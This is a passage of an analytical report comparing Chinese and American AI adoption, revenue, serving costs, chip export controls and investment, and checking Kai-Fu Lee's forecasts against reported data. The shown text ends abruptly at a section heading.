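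Few surveys separate private use from work. A McKinsey survey of March 2025, also cited by CSIS, found that 56 per cent of respondents in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America used AI. In Greater China, 25 per cent used it regularly for work and 31 per cent for both work and private purposes. In North America, the figures were 15 and 42 per cent. Each pair adds up to the regional total, so the survey seems to leave out people who used AI only privately. Among the users it counted, private use was more common in North America. The survey took place before Doubao's recent growth and before Qwen was a consumer app.

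The fairest judgement is that neither country leads in use among its home population. Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries, may provide better evidence. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that standardised global data did not exist before, and that a question people find easy in one country may confuse people in another.

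#### "61% vs. 26%"

*61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), an opinion piece that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran in September, presents the two figures in its title as the number behind "the real US-China AI divide". It is unclear from the headline what the figures measure, and the pair doesn't match any of the adoption surveys above. The 26 is close to Microsoft's 26.3 per cent for the United States, but Microsoft's figure for China was 15.4 per cent. If the 26 came from Microsoft, the 61 must have come from another source, and the headline would be comparing figures produced by different methods. It is not safe to quote the pair as the two countries' rates of AI use.

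### How much people use the apps

In September, Doubao's users opened it 72.0 times on average and spent 132.5 minutes in it. That works out at:

- 132.5 ÷ 72.0 = 1.84 minutes, or about 110 seconds, per session
- 72.0 ÷ 30 = 2.4 sessions a day
- 132.5 ÷ 30 = 4.4 minutes a day

The average Chinese mobile user spent 189.8 hours on their phone that month. If Doubao's users spent a typical amount of time on their phones, the app took up 1.2 per cent of it. DeepSeek's sessions were slightly longer, at about 124 seconds. In the first half of the year, people who used any AI-native app averaged 183 minutes a month across all such apps, or about six minutes a day.

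Short sessions don't mean that the app is poor, since two minutes is long enough to ask a simple question and read the answer. But sessions this short show that chatbots have not displaced older ways of spending time on a phone. Short dramas and short videos accounted for 111.5 per cent of the growth in Chinese mobile use over the year to September. Because that share is above 100 per cent, time spent on the rest of the mobile internet, including AI apps, fell overall. ByteDance's free drama app, Hongguo, had 430 million users in September and had overtaken Doubao.

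#### The fall in Doubao's use

Doubao's sessions per user fell by 6.1 per cent from the previous quarter and its minutes by 7.8 per cent, which implies earlier figures of about 76.7 sessions and 143.7 minutes. DeepSeek's sessions rose by 5.8 per cent and its minutes by 9.5 per cent over the same period, so the time of year can't fully explain Doubao's decline.

Casual newcomers could explain part of the fall, because Doubao had gained about 37 million users since the first-half ranking. A rough calculation shows how large a part:

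| | Users | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | 382 million | 143.7 | 54.9 billion |
| September | 419 million | 132.5 | 55.5 billion |

Total time hardly changed. If the original users had kept up their 143.7 minutes, the newcomers would have added only about 0.6 billion minutes, or 17 minutes each. That is possible for people who have just installed an app, but so low that established users probably cut back a little too. The calculation is approximate because QuestMobile may have produced the two user counts slightly differently.

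Doubao had passed 200 million daily users by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). TechNode also reported that ByteDance was halving the team of about 50 people who worked on Doubao's general chat product and moving some of them to the app's monetization team.

#### American habits

QuestMobile doesn't measure ChatGPT, so there is no comparable American figure for minutes, but there is better evidence on frequency. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots daily, including 16 per cent who use them several times a day. Since 49 per cent use them at all, about half of American users do so daily. This is close to the 47.9 per cent in the Japanese survey, which supports the view that only users were asked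 that survey's frequency question.

Doubao's 200 million daily users are 48 per cent of its monthly users. This share is not quite comparable with survey figures for daily use, because a person who opens Doubao every other day has an even chance of being counted on any given day but might not claim daily use in a survey. Even so, there is little sign that AI is more of a habit in either China or the United States. Age makes a much bigger difference, at least in the United States, where 34 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots daily but only 7 per cent of those over 64.

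Google reports that Gemini makes more than 150 million images a day, which is four or five a month for each monthly user, and that 63 per cent of its users speak to it. These figures give some idea of how people use Gemini, but they can't be compared with QuestMobile's, which are in minutes.

### Two separate markets

ChatGPT's lead in total users does not mean that people chose it over Doubao, because hardly anybody has a free choice between the two.

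China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Before a company can offer a popular chatbot to the public, it must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. An American company could in theory apply, but it would have to censor its product and answer to the Chinese authorities for the product's output.

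American companies also restrict Chinese access to their models. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT users in China, and in July 2024 it began cutting off Chinese developers who used its models through its API. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, even those operating outside China.

Restrictions on Chinese apps vary by country. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law also covered ByteDance's other apps, and its video editor CapCut briefly went offline in the United States along with TikTok in January 2025. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's app blocked in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of it for about two months. Several governments forbid the app on official devices.

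The second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright, according to the introduction to Guancha.cn's interview with Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). A ban on models would reach further than a ban on apps because it could also affect American products that run on Chinese open-weight models.

One way to allow for the divided market is to compare each app's users with the number of people who could use it. About six billion people are online worldwide, and QuestMobile counts 1.28 billion mobile internet users in China. That leaves ChatGPT with about 4.7 billion potential users, of whom roughly a quarter use it each week. Doubao reaches a third of its potential users each month and about a sixth each day, so its weekly share must be between the two. By this measure the two apps have done about equally well, and ChatGPT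 has more users because its potential market is more than three times as large.

The comparison slightly favors Doubao because Doubao faces only Chinese rivals, while ChatGPT competes with Gemini, Meta AI and Claude, and in most countries with DeepSeek too.

### Chinese apps abroad

The Chinese AI products with the largest foreign audiences are mostly tools for editing videos and photos. CapCut has 736 million monthly mobile users, far more than Doubao has now. At least 19 of the 22 Chinese-made apps in Andreessen Horowitz's August 2025 mobile list had most of their users outside China. A comparison of chatbots alone would leave out this strength.

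Yet it isn't enough to put China ahead on users abroad. Pew's 49 per cent equals about 130 million American adults. Even if all of them used both ChatGPT and Gemini, Sensor Tower's May estimates would leave the two apps with about 1.5 billion users outside the United States, counting twice anyone who uses both. That is double CapCut's total, which includes its American users and many people who edit videos without using its AI features. The other Chinese apps in the ranking would have to make up the difference, and Meta AI and Claude would add to the American total.

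Chinese chatbots have been less successful abroad. ByteDance keeps Doubao for China and launched a separate chatbot, Cici, for foreign markets. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, which showed that Americans will install a Chinese assistant. But Americans downloaded the Kimi app only 86,000 times in the week after Moonshot released K3, which is very few for a model that had come close to the leading American ones. People who are satisfied with their current assistant need a strong reason to switch, and an improvement that shows up mainly in benchmarks may not be enough.

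### What developers use

Chinese media often cite another ranking, in which China is far ahead. In the week of 21 September, Chinese models processed 62.22 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 14.2 trillion for American models, according to *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (Cheng Yu, 2026) in China Daily. It was the 22nd week in which Chinese models led. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 19.6 trillion tokens, followed by Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash with 16.3 trillion. Space Bunny Alpha came third. Its developer is anonymous, but some testers suspect it is the Chinese start-up MiniMax.

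The article treats this as "global" usage, but OpenRouter is a single marketplace. Its customers are mainly developers who want to switch easily between models. People chatting with ChatGPT or Doubao don't go through it, and neither do companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The most popular American products are therefore almost absent from the count.

Token counts also reflect the amount of work machines do more than the number of people served. Suppose a developer's coding agent rereads a large program all day and uses 50 million tokens. It would count for as much as 10,000 people who each asked one question that took 5,000 tokens. Cheap models attract this kind of heavy use, which may be why two "Flash" models topped the list. Developers usually give that name to their faster and cheaper versions. Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and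 Economics, told China Daily that the result was due to price, open-source availability and a wider range of enterprise demand.

Some of those tokens serve consumers through apps that independent developers build on Chinese models, but under the scoring rule, each app counts toward the country of the company that runs it. The OpenRouter figures are good evidence for Lee's later claim that Chinese models would spread around the world as Android did, but they have little bearing on his forecast about applications.

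## Who pays, and what it costs to serve them

Lee expected China to trail the United States in enterprise AI because Chinese companies would not pay for software subscriptions. In November 2026 Tencent and ByteDance published figures that seem to contradict him. WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office work, was earning more than $500 million a year eight months after its launch. ByteDance's rival product, Doubao Work, took three months to pass 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual revenue from business customers, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

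### What the two figures cover

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, calculated WorkBuddy's annualised revenue figure from the seven days before the company's earnings call on 18 November, which implies that WorkBuddy took in roughly $9.6 million that week. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, pointed out that this was a favourable week to measure because Tencent had just released a new model and ended a free promotion. The figure is also gross, so it includes money that Tencent pays other companies for some of the models WorkBuddy runs on. Tencent did not disclose how much it pays them.

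Some of the $500 million is probably consumer revenue, since individuals can buy WorkBuddy too. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan comes only from businesses. ByteDance calls it "annual recurring revenue", according to *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). Companies normally use that term for subscriptions and other repeat contracts, so some Chinese businesses may be paying the kind of fee Lee thought they would refuse. ByteDance has not explained how it charges them.

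American companies earn far more. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and more than half came from business customers (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, earned $16.96 billion.

| Seller | Revenue at an annual rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
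| Anthropic | $67.8 billion | Third quarter times four, all customers |
| OpenAI, business customers | Over $20 billion | Half of the third quarter times four |
| WorkBuddy | Over $0.5 billion | One week in November, businesses and individuals |
| Doubao Work | Over $0.3 billion | Business customers, November |

The two American figures are not quite comparable. When a cloud company sells Claude to its own customers, Anthropic records the sale as revenue, but OpenAI sometimes records only its share of a partner's sale (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's total also includes revenue from individual Claude subscribers.

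About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Those customers alone spent at least $2.5 billion, three times what WorkBuddy and Doubao Work together would earn in a year at their November rates. The Chinese figure leaves out Alibaba's office products and sales of models through cloud services, but these would have to be very large to close the gap.

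Lee's forecast was about "adoption", though, which revenue measures imperfectly. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November and Doubao Work had more than 8 million. Tencent counts 60 of China's 100 largest companies as WorkBuddy customers, although it may count a company when only one department has bought the product.

WorkBuddy earns about $50 a year per daily user, or $4 a month. Employers pay an average of just under $75 a month for each person who uses Claude on an Enterprise plan for work other than coding (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). WorkBuddy earns less partly because many of its users pay nothing. China is clearly behind in spending on enterprise AI, but it may not be far behind in the number of people using AI at work.

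### Tokens instead of subscriptions

Tencent was wary of business software for years. Lau said it changed its mind because customers can't pirate an AI service that runs on Tencent's servers, and because an agent can do enough different jobs in a company to be worth paying for.

WorkBuddy also charges for tokens, so customers pay according to how much work it does for them. Lau compared this to online games, which earned much more once players could buy in-game items. A flat fee of 200 yuan a month would put off someone who needs an agent twice a month and undercharge someone who runs one all day. Charging by the token lets the occasional user pay 10 yuan, and Lau said some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan ($6,000) a month.

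Chinese customers have accepted paying by the token, a form of paying per use, which Lee thought they would resist. In October 2025, VentureBeat quoted him as saying that China needed a business model that "isn't just pay per software per use or per month basis", and that nobody there would find one soon.

Lower wages, rather than habits, could also explain low Chinese spending. In *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026), the angel investor Jun Xu argues that the market for AI depends on the cost of white-collar labour. An agent that saves an employee ten hours a month is worth up to $500 to an employer who pays $50 an hour, but at most $100 to one who pays $10. The second employer will spend less, however the seller charges.

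Ngai and Leung think that Chinese companies are unwilling to pay for services and often build their own software. They estimate that the Chinese software market is about a quarter the size of the $237 billion American one. If habit is the main obstacle, charging by the token should let China catch up quickly. If wages are the main obstacle, Chinese revenue will grow fast from a small base and then level off well below America's. WorkBuddy's revenue grew more than fivefold from the second quarter to the third, as we would expect for a new product under either explanation.

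Lee later offered a third reason, saying in December that many large companies had not managed to raise their profits by even 5 per cent with AI (凤凰网). Such companies have good reason not to pay more, whichever country they are in.

The November figures support a narrower version of Lee's claim. China lags far behind in enterprise AI revenue, but "Chinese companies won't pay" is too strong, because a growing number pay modest amounts for work that an agent has done.

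### How a consumer assistant earns money

A subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer uses the product, so the heaviest users may cost more to serve than they pay. Advertising revenue grows with use, because each question is another chance to show an ad. Under a commission model, the company takes a share of what people buy through the assistant, so it earns nothing from a user who only wants help with homework.

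An invented assistant with one million monthly users shows how different the amounts can be:

| Source | Assumptions | Income per month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 5% of users pay $20 | $1,000,000 |
| Commission | 10% of users make one $30 purchase, and the company keeps 3% | $90,000 |
| Advertising | 100 questions per user, an ad with one in 20, $10 per thousand ads | $50,000 |

Under these assumptions, commission would match subscription revenue only if every user made about one purchase a month. A real company's proportions could easily differ. An ad beside a question about mortgages is worth much more than one beside a question about the weather, and Alibaba can earn both commission and advertising revenue from a sale on Taobao.

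### What consumers bring in

OpenAI is the only one of the five largest companies whose consumer revenue outsiders can estimate. If business customers provided slightly more than half of its third-quarter revenue, consumers provided a little under $5 billion. That is about $1.40 a month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Company | Consumer AI revenue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A little under $5 billion in the third quarter |
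| Google | No separate figure for Gemini |
| ByteDance | No figure for Doubao |
| Alibaba | No separate figure for the Qwen app |
| Tencent | No separate figure for Yuanbao or its WeChat assistant |

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ChatGPT ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That was just after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year is the safer number to use.

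Tencent's accounts show how hard it is to separate AI income from other income. Its advertising revenue rose by 19 per cent in the third quarter, an increase of 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion), to 43.0 billion yuan. In its results announcement, Tencent attributed part of the increase to AI that chooses ads and recommends videos. None of this counts as consumer AI, because the viewers have not asked an AI for anything, but Tencent still earns money from AI without charging its users.

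The United States almost certainly leads on consumer revenue. All the Chinese products together would need to earn about $4 billion a quarter to tie with OpenAI under the 25 per cent rule, while Tencent's entire advertising business earns about $6.5 billion. ByteDance was still moving staff from Doubao's chat team to its monetization team in the autumn, so Doubao is unlikely to be earning that much yet. CapCut sells subscriptions abroad and may be China's best consumer AI business, but ByteDance doesn't publish CapCut's revenue.

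### Can Chinese companies profit without subscriptions?

In the November interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Lee said, "Never doubt Chinese ability to find a way to make money." He cites Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance as precedents, and they are fair examples of companies that gave a product away or sold it very cheaply and later made large profits. But he chose them after they had succeeded. The Chinese bicycle-sharing company Ofo raised about $2 billion on the same reasoning and collapsed.

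Each extra use also costs more in AI than in older internet businesses. Once Pinduoduo has built a shopping app, showing a page to one more customer costs it almost nothing. An AI assistant has to run a new computation for every answer, which costs money, so a free product can lose more as it gains users.

Tencent can afford to wait for its newer AI products to become profitable. These products, including WorkBuddy, Yuanbao and the Hy models, reduced its third-quarter operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion), according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). That is 18 per cent of the 83.3 billion yuan Tencent would have made without them. At its November rate, WorkBuddy brings in about $125 million a quarter.

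OpenAI's and Tencent's results fit Lee's contrast between the two countries well. According to Dina, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, slightly more than the $10 billion Lee had imagined. Tencent made a net profit of 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter despite its AI losses. Games in China alone brought in 47.6 billion yuan in revenue, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*.

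But nothing here shows that Chinese companies have found a better way to profit from consumers. OpenAI already sells advertising on a large scale and Meta plans to make its money from commission, so the methods Lee regards as a Chinese speciality are now common to both countries. WorkBuddy, the clearest Chinese success so far, makes its money by charging customers directly. Chinese consumers do pay for some subscriptions, and Tencent had 253 million paid subscriptions to services such as video and music in the third quarter, though that was 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

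### What it costs to answer

A rough estimate of serving cost multiplies four numbers:

daily cost = users × requests per user × tokens per request × price per token

Ngai and Leung report that in late 2025 DeepSeek charged about 3 yuan (roughly 50 cents) per million output tokens. They put this at a twentieth of the cost of ChatGPT at the time, which implies that ChatGPT cost about $10 per million. The table applies both prices to a hypothetical free chatbot with 200 million daily users, about as many as Doubao has. The last column replaces the chatbot's five short answers with one agent task that uses half a million tokens.

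| | Chatbot, cheap model | Chatbot, expensive model | Agent, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Requests per user per day | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokens per day | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Cost per day | $1 million | $20 million | $50 million |
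| Cost per year | $365 million | $7.3 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Cost per user per year | $1.83 | $36.50 | $91.25 |

Advertising could pay for a chatbot that uses the cheap model. ChatGPT's ads earned about $1.70 a year per weekly user before the holidays, close to the $1.83 cost in the first column, and someone who uses an app every day will see more ads than the average weekly user. The same income would cover only about 5 per cent of the cost of the expensive model. This is the best argument for Lee's view that a good enough model at a low price suits a free consumer product better than the best model at a high price.

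The calculation uses the prices developers pay, which include the seller's profit or loss. It also applies the output rate to every token, although text the model only reads is cheaper. This lower rate reduces costs most for agents, because they resend the same documents at each step and providers charge very little for text the model has just processed.

WorkBuddy shows how large that effect may be. In early November it was using more than 100 trillion tokens a day, the same as the invented agent, but with only 10 million users, or about 10 million tokens per user. At $500 million a year, WorkBuddy earns 1.4 cents per million tokens. Repeated text and the free promotion probably explain much of that low figure, though Tencent may also be selling at a loss.

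### How scarce chips limit a free product

A company can pay its electricity bill with profits from games, but it can't serve 100 trillion tokens a day without enough chips. The agent uses 50 times as many tokens as the chatbot, so the company would need many times as many chips to offer it, however much money it had. Without them, it has to limit use, make people wait or give them a weaker model.

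Efficient models lower costs and ease the chip shortage. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Tencent says Hy4 flash, the smaller version of its newest model, also makes answers much cheaper to produce.

Paying customers compete with free users for the same chips. In the third quarter Tencent gave more of its computing power to businesses that rent chips or models from its cloud division. Meanwhile Xiaowei, the assistant Tencent is building into WeChat, was still in limited testing. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users in November, while WeChat has 1.45 billion monthly accounts, including those abroad. Tencent has not said that a chip shortage is holding Xiaowei back, and it has good reasons to be careful with software that can act inside an app people use for payments. But offering a capable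 free agent to everyone on WeChat would require a huge amount of computing power.

#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department limited this too, with a rule that bars overseas data centres from providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

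Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Those are enough to serve a modest product but far too few to train a leading model.

Lau said the rule would slow the training of Tencent's next Hy model, but for now he did not expect it to affect Tencent's cloud revenue or its ability to answer users' requests (卫夕指北). The rule therefore matters to Lee's consumer forecast mainly because it could make Chinese models fall further behind. It could also hurt consumer products if Tencent has to move chips in China from answering requests to training.

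Domestic chips help, but Ngai and Leung write that the best Chinese ones still lag behind imports and that data centres are straining some regional power grids. Nvidia's chips also remain on the market, and The Information has reported sales to China worth more than $7 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the controls would speed up China's own chip industry. He may prove right in the long run, but that won't increase Tencent's chip supply this year.

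In the November interview, Lee called it a misconception that the controls are the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less computing power. He said these companies are naturally more frugal. Tencent's recent behaviour makes this hard to accept, because it shows that the company wants more chips. Its capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times what it had been a year earlier, and it also paid 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) in advance for computing power.

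### How much each country invests

Lee estimated in December that China invests less than 10 per cent as much in AI as the United States, but he did not say what he counted as investment. Ngai and Leung give a similar ratio for early 2025, when private investment in AI was twelve times as high in the United States as in China, which puts China at about 8 per cent of the American level.

American companies are certainly spending on a scale that no Chinese company has matched:

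- Anthropic has committed itself to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, over many years (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has $130 billion left (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).
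- Analysts expect SpaceX, which is building data centres for AI, to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX失去特斯拉面临千亿美元AI融资难题* (2026). Part of that is for rockets and satellites.

Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, on capital projects in the third quarter. If all of that was for AI and no other Chinese company spent anything, American companies would still have to spend more than $120 billion a quarter for Lee's 10 per cent ratio to hold. The American total may well be that high. But Alibaba and ByteDance also invest heavily, so the ratio now seems to fit 2025 better than late 2026.

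Costs are also lower in China. Ngai and Leung put an AI engineer's pay there at about $57,000 a year, far below American levels, and local governments subsidise land and electricity for data centres. State investment makes the total cost harder to establish. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025.

Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt in June, but its spending left it with 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash in September. Lau expects the pressure to ease considerably in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026). Tencent still makes a profit every quarter, as Lee said Chinese companies must, but it is no longer especially frugal.

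### Are Chinese AI companies overvalued?

Some of the executives and investors who praised China's apps at the June summit in Shenzhen also thought that its AI companies were becoming overvalued. The case against the valuations is that Chinese customers pay little and chips are scarce, as the figures above show. According to 凤凰网, nearly 1,000 language models compete in China, which makes it hard for any company to raise prices.

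Start-ups that publish their models also face competition from anyone with the chips to run those models and sell access to them. Doubao Work offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models alongside ByteDance's own. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the biggest customer of almost every Chinese developer of open-weight models. These purchases bring the start-ups revenue, but Tencent keeps the users and can switch suppliers.

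Defenders of the forecast can reply that today's revenue is a poor guide to the future of companies growing this fast. A company with $500 million in annual revenue that doubles every year will reach $4 billion in three years. Chinese companies also have much lower costs to recover, and they can sell abroad, where some customers pay more. Lee's company, 01.AI, has supplied a mining company in Perth, Australia, with agents that schedule trains and draw up purchase orders.

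American valuations are not obviously safer. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was seeking $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Those valuations are 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue and about 21 times Anthropic's. OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, 20 per cent below the company's expectations (Forlini). Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

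The warning is most convincing for Chinese start-ups whose main asset is a model that others can download. It applies much less to Tencent, whose games and advertising would still be very profitable if WorkBuddy failed. Lee's consumer forecast depends mostly on companies like Tencent, so a crash in AI start-up valuations would not necessarily make it wrong. These companies might even gain, because they could hire the start-ups' engineers more cheaply.

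## How Lee's other forecasts turned out

Lee has been making public forecasts about Chinese and American AI since 2018, and most of their deadlines have passed. He has usually expected things to happen in China sooner than they did.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | China will overtake the United States in AI | 2028 | Open, but China's models are still behind |
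| 2019 | Half the world will use mostly Chinese software | About 2024 | Wrong |
| May 2024 | 2024 will be "explosive" for AI applications in China | End of 2024 | About a year early |
| January 2025 | 2025 will be the year of AI apps, and China will shine in them | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| March 2025 | Chinese model development will narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance | None | Wrong so far |
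| Early 2026 | People will buy the first AI-first devices | End of 2026 | Wrong on a strict reading |

### *AI Superpowers*

*How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summed up Lee's book as predicting that China would overtake the United States within a decade. Lee's argument began with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. In a 2018 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he called deep learning the only real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research. He thought most of the remaining work was to apply it, which takes competent engineers more than geniuses.

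SuperSummary's study guide *AI Superpowers* quotes the four things Lee thought a country needed: plenty of data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained scientists and a supportive government. He believed China's main advantage was data. He told the Council that a Chinese app might have three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and collect three to four times as much data on each, because people in China used their phones for everything from bicycle hire to taxes. Multiplying the two gives nine to 16 times as much data, and Lee put the figure at ten times.

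Lee granted that the United States had ten times as many top researchers. But he argued that China had more ordinary AI engineers, so it could build products even if it was unlikely to "disrupt AI". He also said the Chinese government rewarded early investment, while American politicians punished any public spending that went wrong.

By 2026 Lee's case for China in consumer AI rested mainly on its entrepreneurs. In 2018 he called them "gladiators" who fight for "winner take all" and want everyone else to lose. He now uses "winner takes all" to describe the American labs and compares the Chinese labs to a study group. Chinese companies could fit both descriptions, since they can share their models and still fight over users, but the study group comparison was not part of his original argument.

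#### The numbers

The book divides AI into four "waves", which Lee also described in an adapted essay, *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018). For each wave, he estimated how China and the United States compared in 2018 and how they would compare five years later. The table gives China's number in each estimate, and the two countries' numbers add up to 100.

| Wave | Examples | China in 2018 | China in 2023 (forecast) | What had happened by 2023 |
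|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommendations, targeted advertising | 50 | 60 | TikTok set the standard for short video, but Google and Meta earned far more from advertising |
| Business AI | Loan decisions, fraud detection | 10 | 30 | The United States still led |
| Perception AI | Face and speech recognition | 60 | 80 | China was ahead in face recognition and surveillance cameras |
| Autonomous AI | Driverless cars, robots | 10 | 50 | Waymo and Baidu were both running driverless taxis |

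Lee was probably right about which country would lead in business and perception AI, and parity in driverless cars was a reasonable guess. Nobody can check his exact numbers because he did not say what they measure, which could be shares of some total or the odds of leading. If they are odds, a 60–40 forecast should be wrong four times in ten, so one result can't refute it.

Lee's 2026 forecast grew directly out of his internet AI estimate. In both, he expected China's internet companies to get ahead by working harder on products, but left it unclear what being ahead meant. TikTok is good evidence that a Chinese company can build a better product and make its American rivals copy it. But recommendation engines like TikTok's are not consumer AI in the sense used here, since users don't ask them for anything. So even a clear Chinese win in internet AI in 2023 would have been only indirect evidence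 about chatbots and agents.

#### What the book missed

Generative AI doesn't fit any of the four waves. Lee had warned the Council that his argument assumed no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning would come. He said this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one came. Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year before Lee's five-year estimates were due.

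China's data advantage mattered much less than Lee expected. Records of which bicycles people hired in Hangzhou were little help in training language models, which learn mostly from text. Much of that text is on the public internet, where American labs could collect it as easily as anyone.

In January 2025, The Wire China wrote that what Lee foresaw had not yet happened. China's AI industry was a quarter the size of America's and about as big as Britain's, according to the data company Glass.AI. Arun Sundararajan, the New York University professor who thought the United States was ahead in products, called the forecast of Chinese leadership "premature". James Andrew Lewis of the think tank CSIS told a story, which he admitted was apocryphal, about a Chinese official phoning Lee to ask why the Americans had come up with ChatGPT.

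DeepSeek released R1 the same month, and the criticism soon looked too harsh. Lee had also predicted that China and the United States would be much closer to each other than to any other country, which has held up well for AI models. The decade in his forecast runs until 2028, and China, four to eight months behind, could still take the lead.

Other accounts of the forecast give shorter deadlines. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reported Lee as saying that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as little as two years. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's book, which estimated that the United States would still lead business AI by 70 to 30 after five years. Barrett's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (November 2018) reported that, according to the book, China would overtake the United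 States "soon". It is fairest to judge Lee by the book's own estimates.

#### Half the world's software

According to The Wire China, Lee predicted at an American conference in 2019 that a "parallel universe" would emerge in about five years, with roughly half the world using mostly American software and the other half mostly Chinese. He was right that the two countries' technology would separate. OpenAI now blocks users in China, and India has banned dozens of Chinese apps.

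Lee's forecast that half of the world's internet users would rely mostly on Chinese software was wrong. China has about a fifth of the world's internet users, so another three in ten would have had to come from other countries. Many people outside China use TikTok or CapCut, but usually on a phone that runs Google's or Apple's software, alongside WhatsApp, YouTube and Google Search. Lee's more recent claim that Chinese models will become the Android of AI is a new version of this forecast, and he has not given it a date.

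### The explosion of apps

In May 2024 Lee told Bloomberg that the year would be "explosive for generative AI applications in China", as Rai (2024) reported in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*. His own company, 01.AI, had just released Wanzhi, a free assistant for office tasks, and Lee was appearing in videos on Douyin to teach people how to use it. He said that no Chinese chatbot had been good enough until then.

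China's official count of AI users rose by 353 million in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined, so the explosion of AI applications came a year later than Lee had forecast. He had already moved the date by the end of 2024. In an interview published that December, the interviewer described an "explosion of applications" as Lee's major prediction for 2025 (Sun, 2024).

A month later he made the new forecast himself at a conference in Hong Kong. He said that 2025 would be "the year of AI apps" and that people would "see China shine again in apps", because the Chinese teams that had built TikTok and Temu knew how to find out what users wanted. He was right that use of AI apps would grow fast that year, and DeepSeek's app topped the American download chart within weeks. But the products that his argument depends on most came later than he forecast. Alibaba relaunched Qwen only in November,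 and its shopping and travel services followed in 2026.

#### What his own company did

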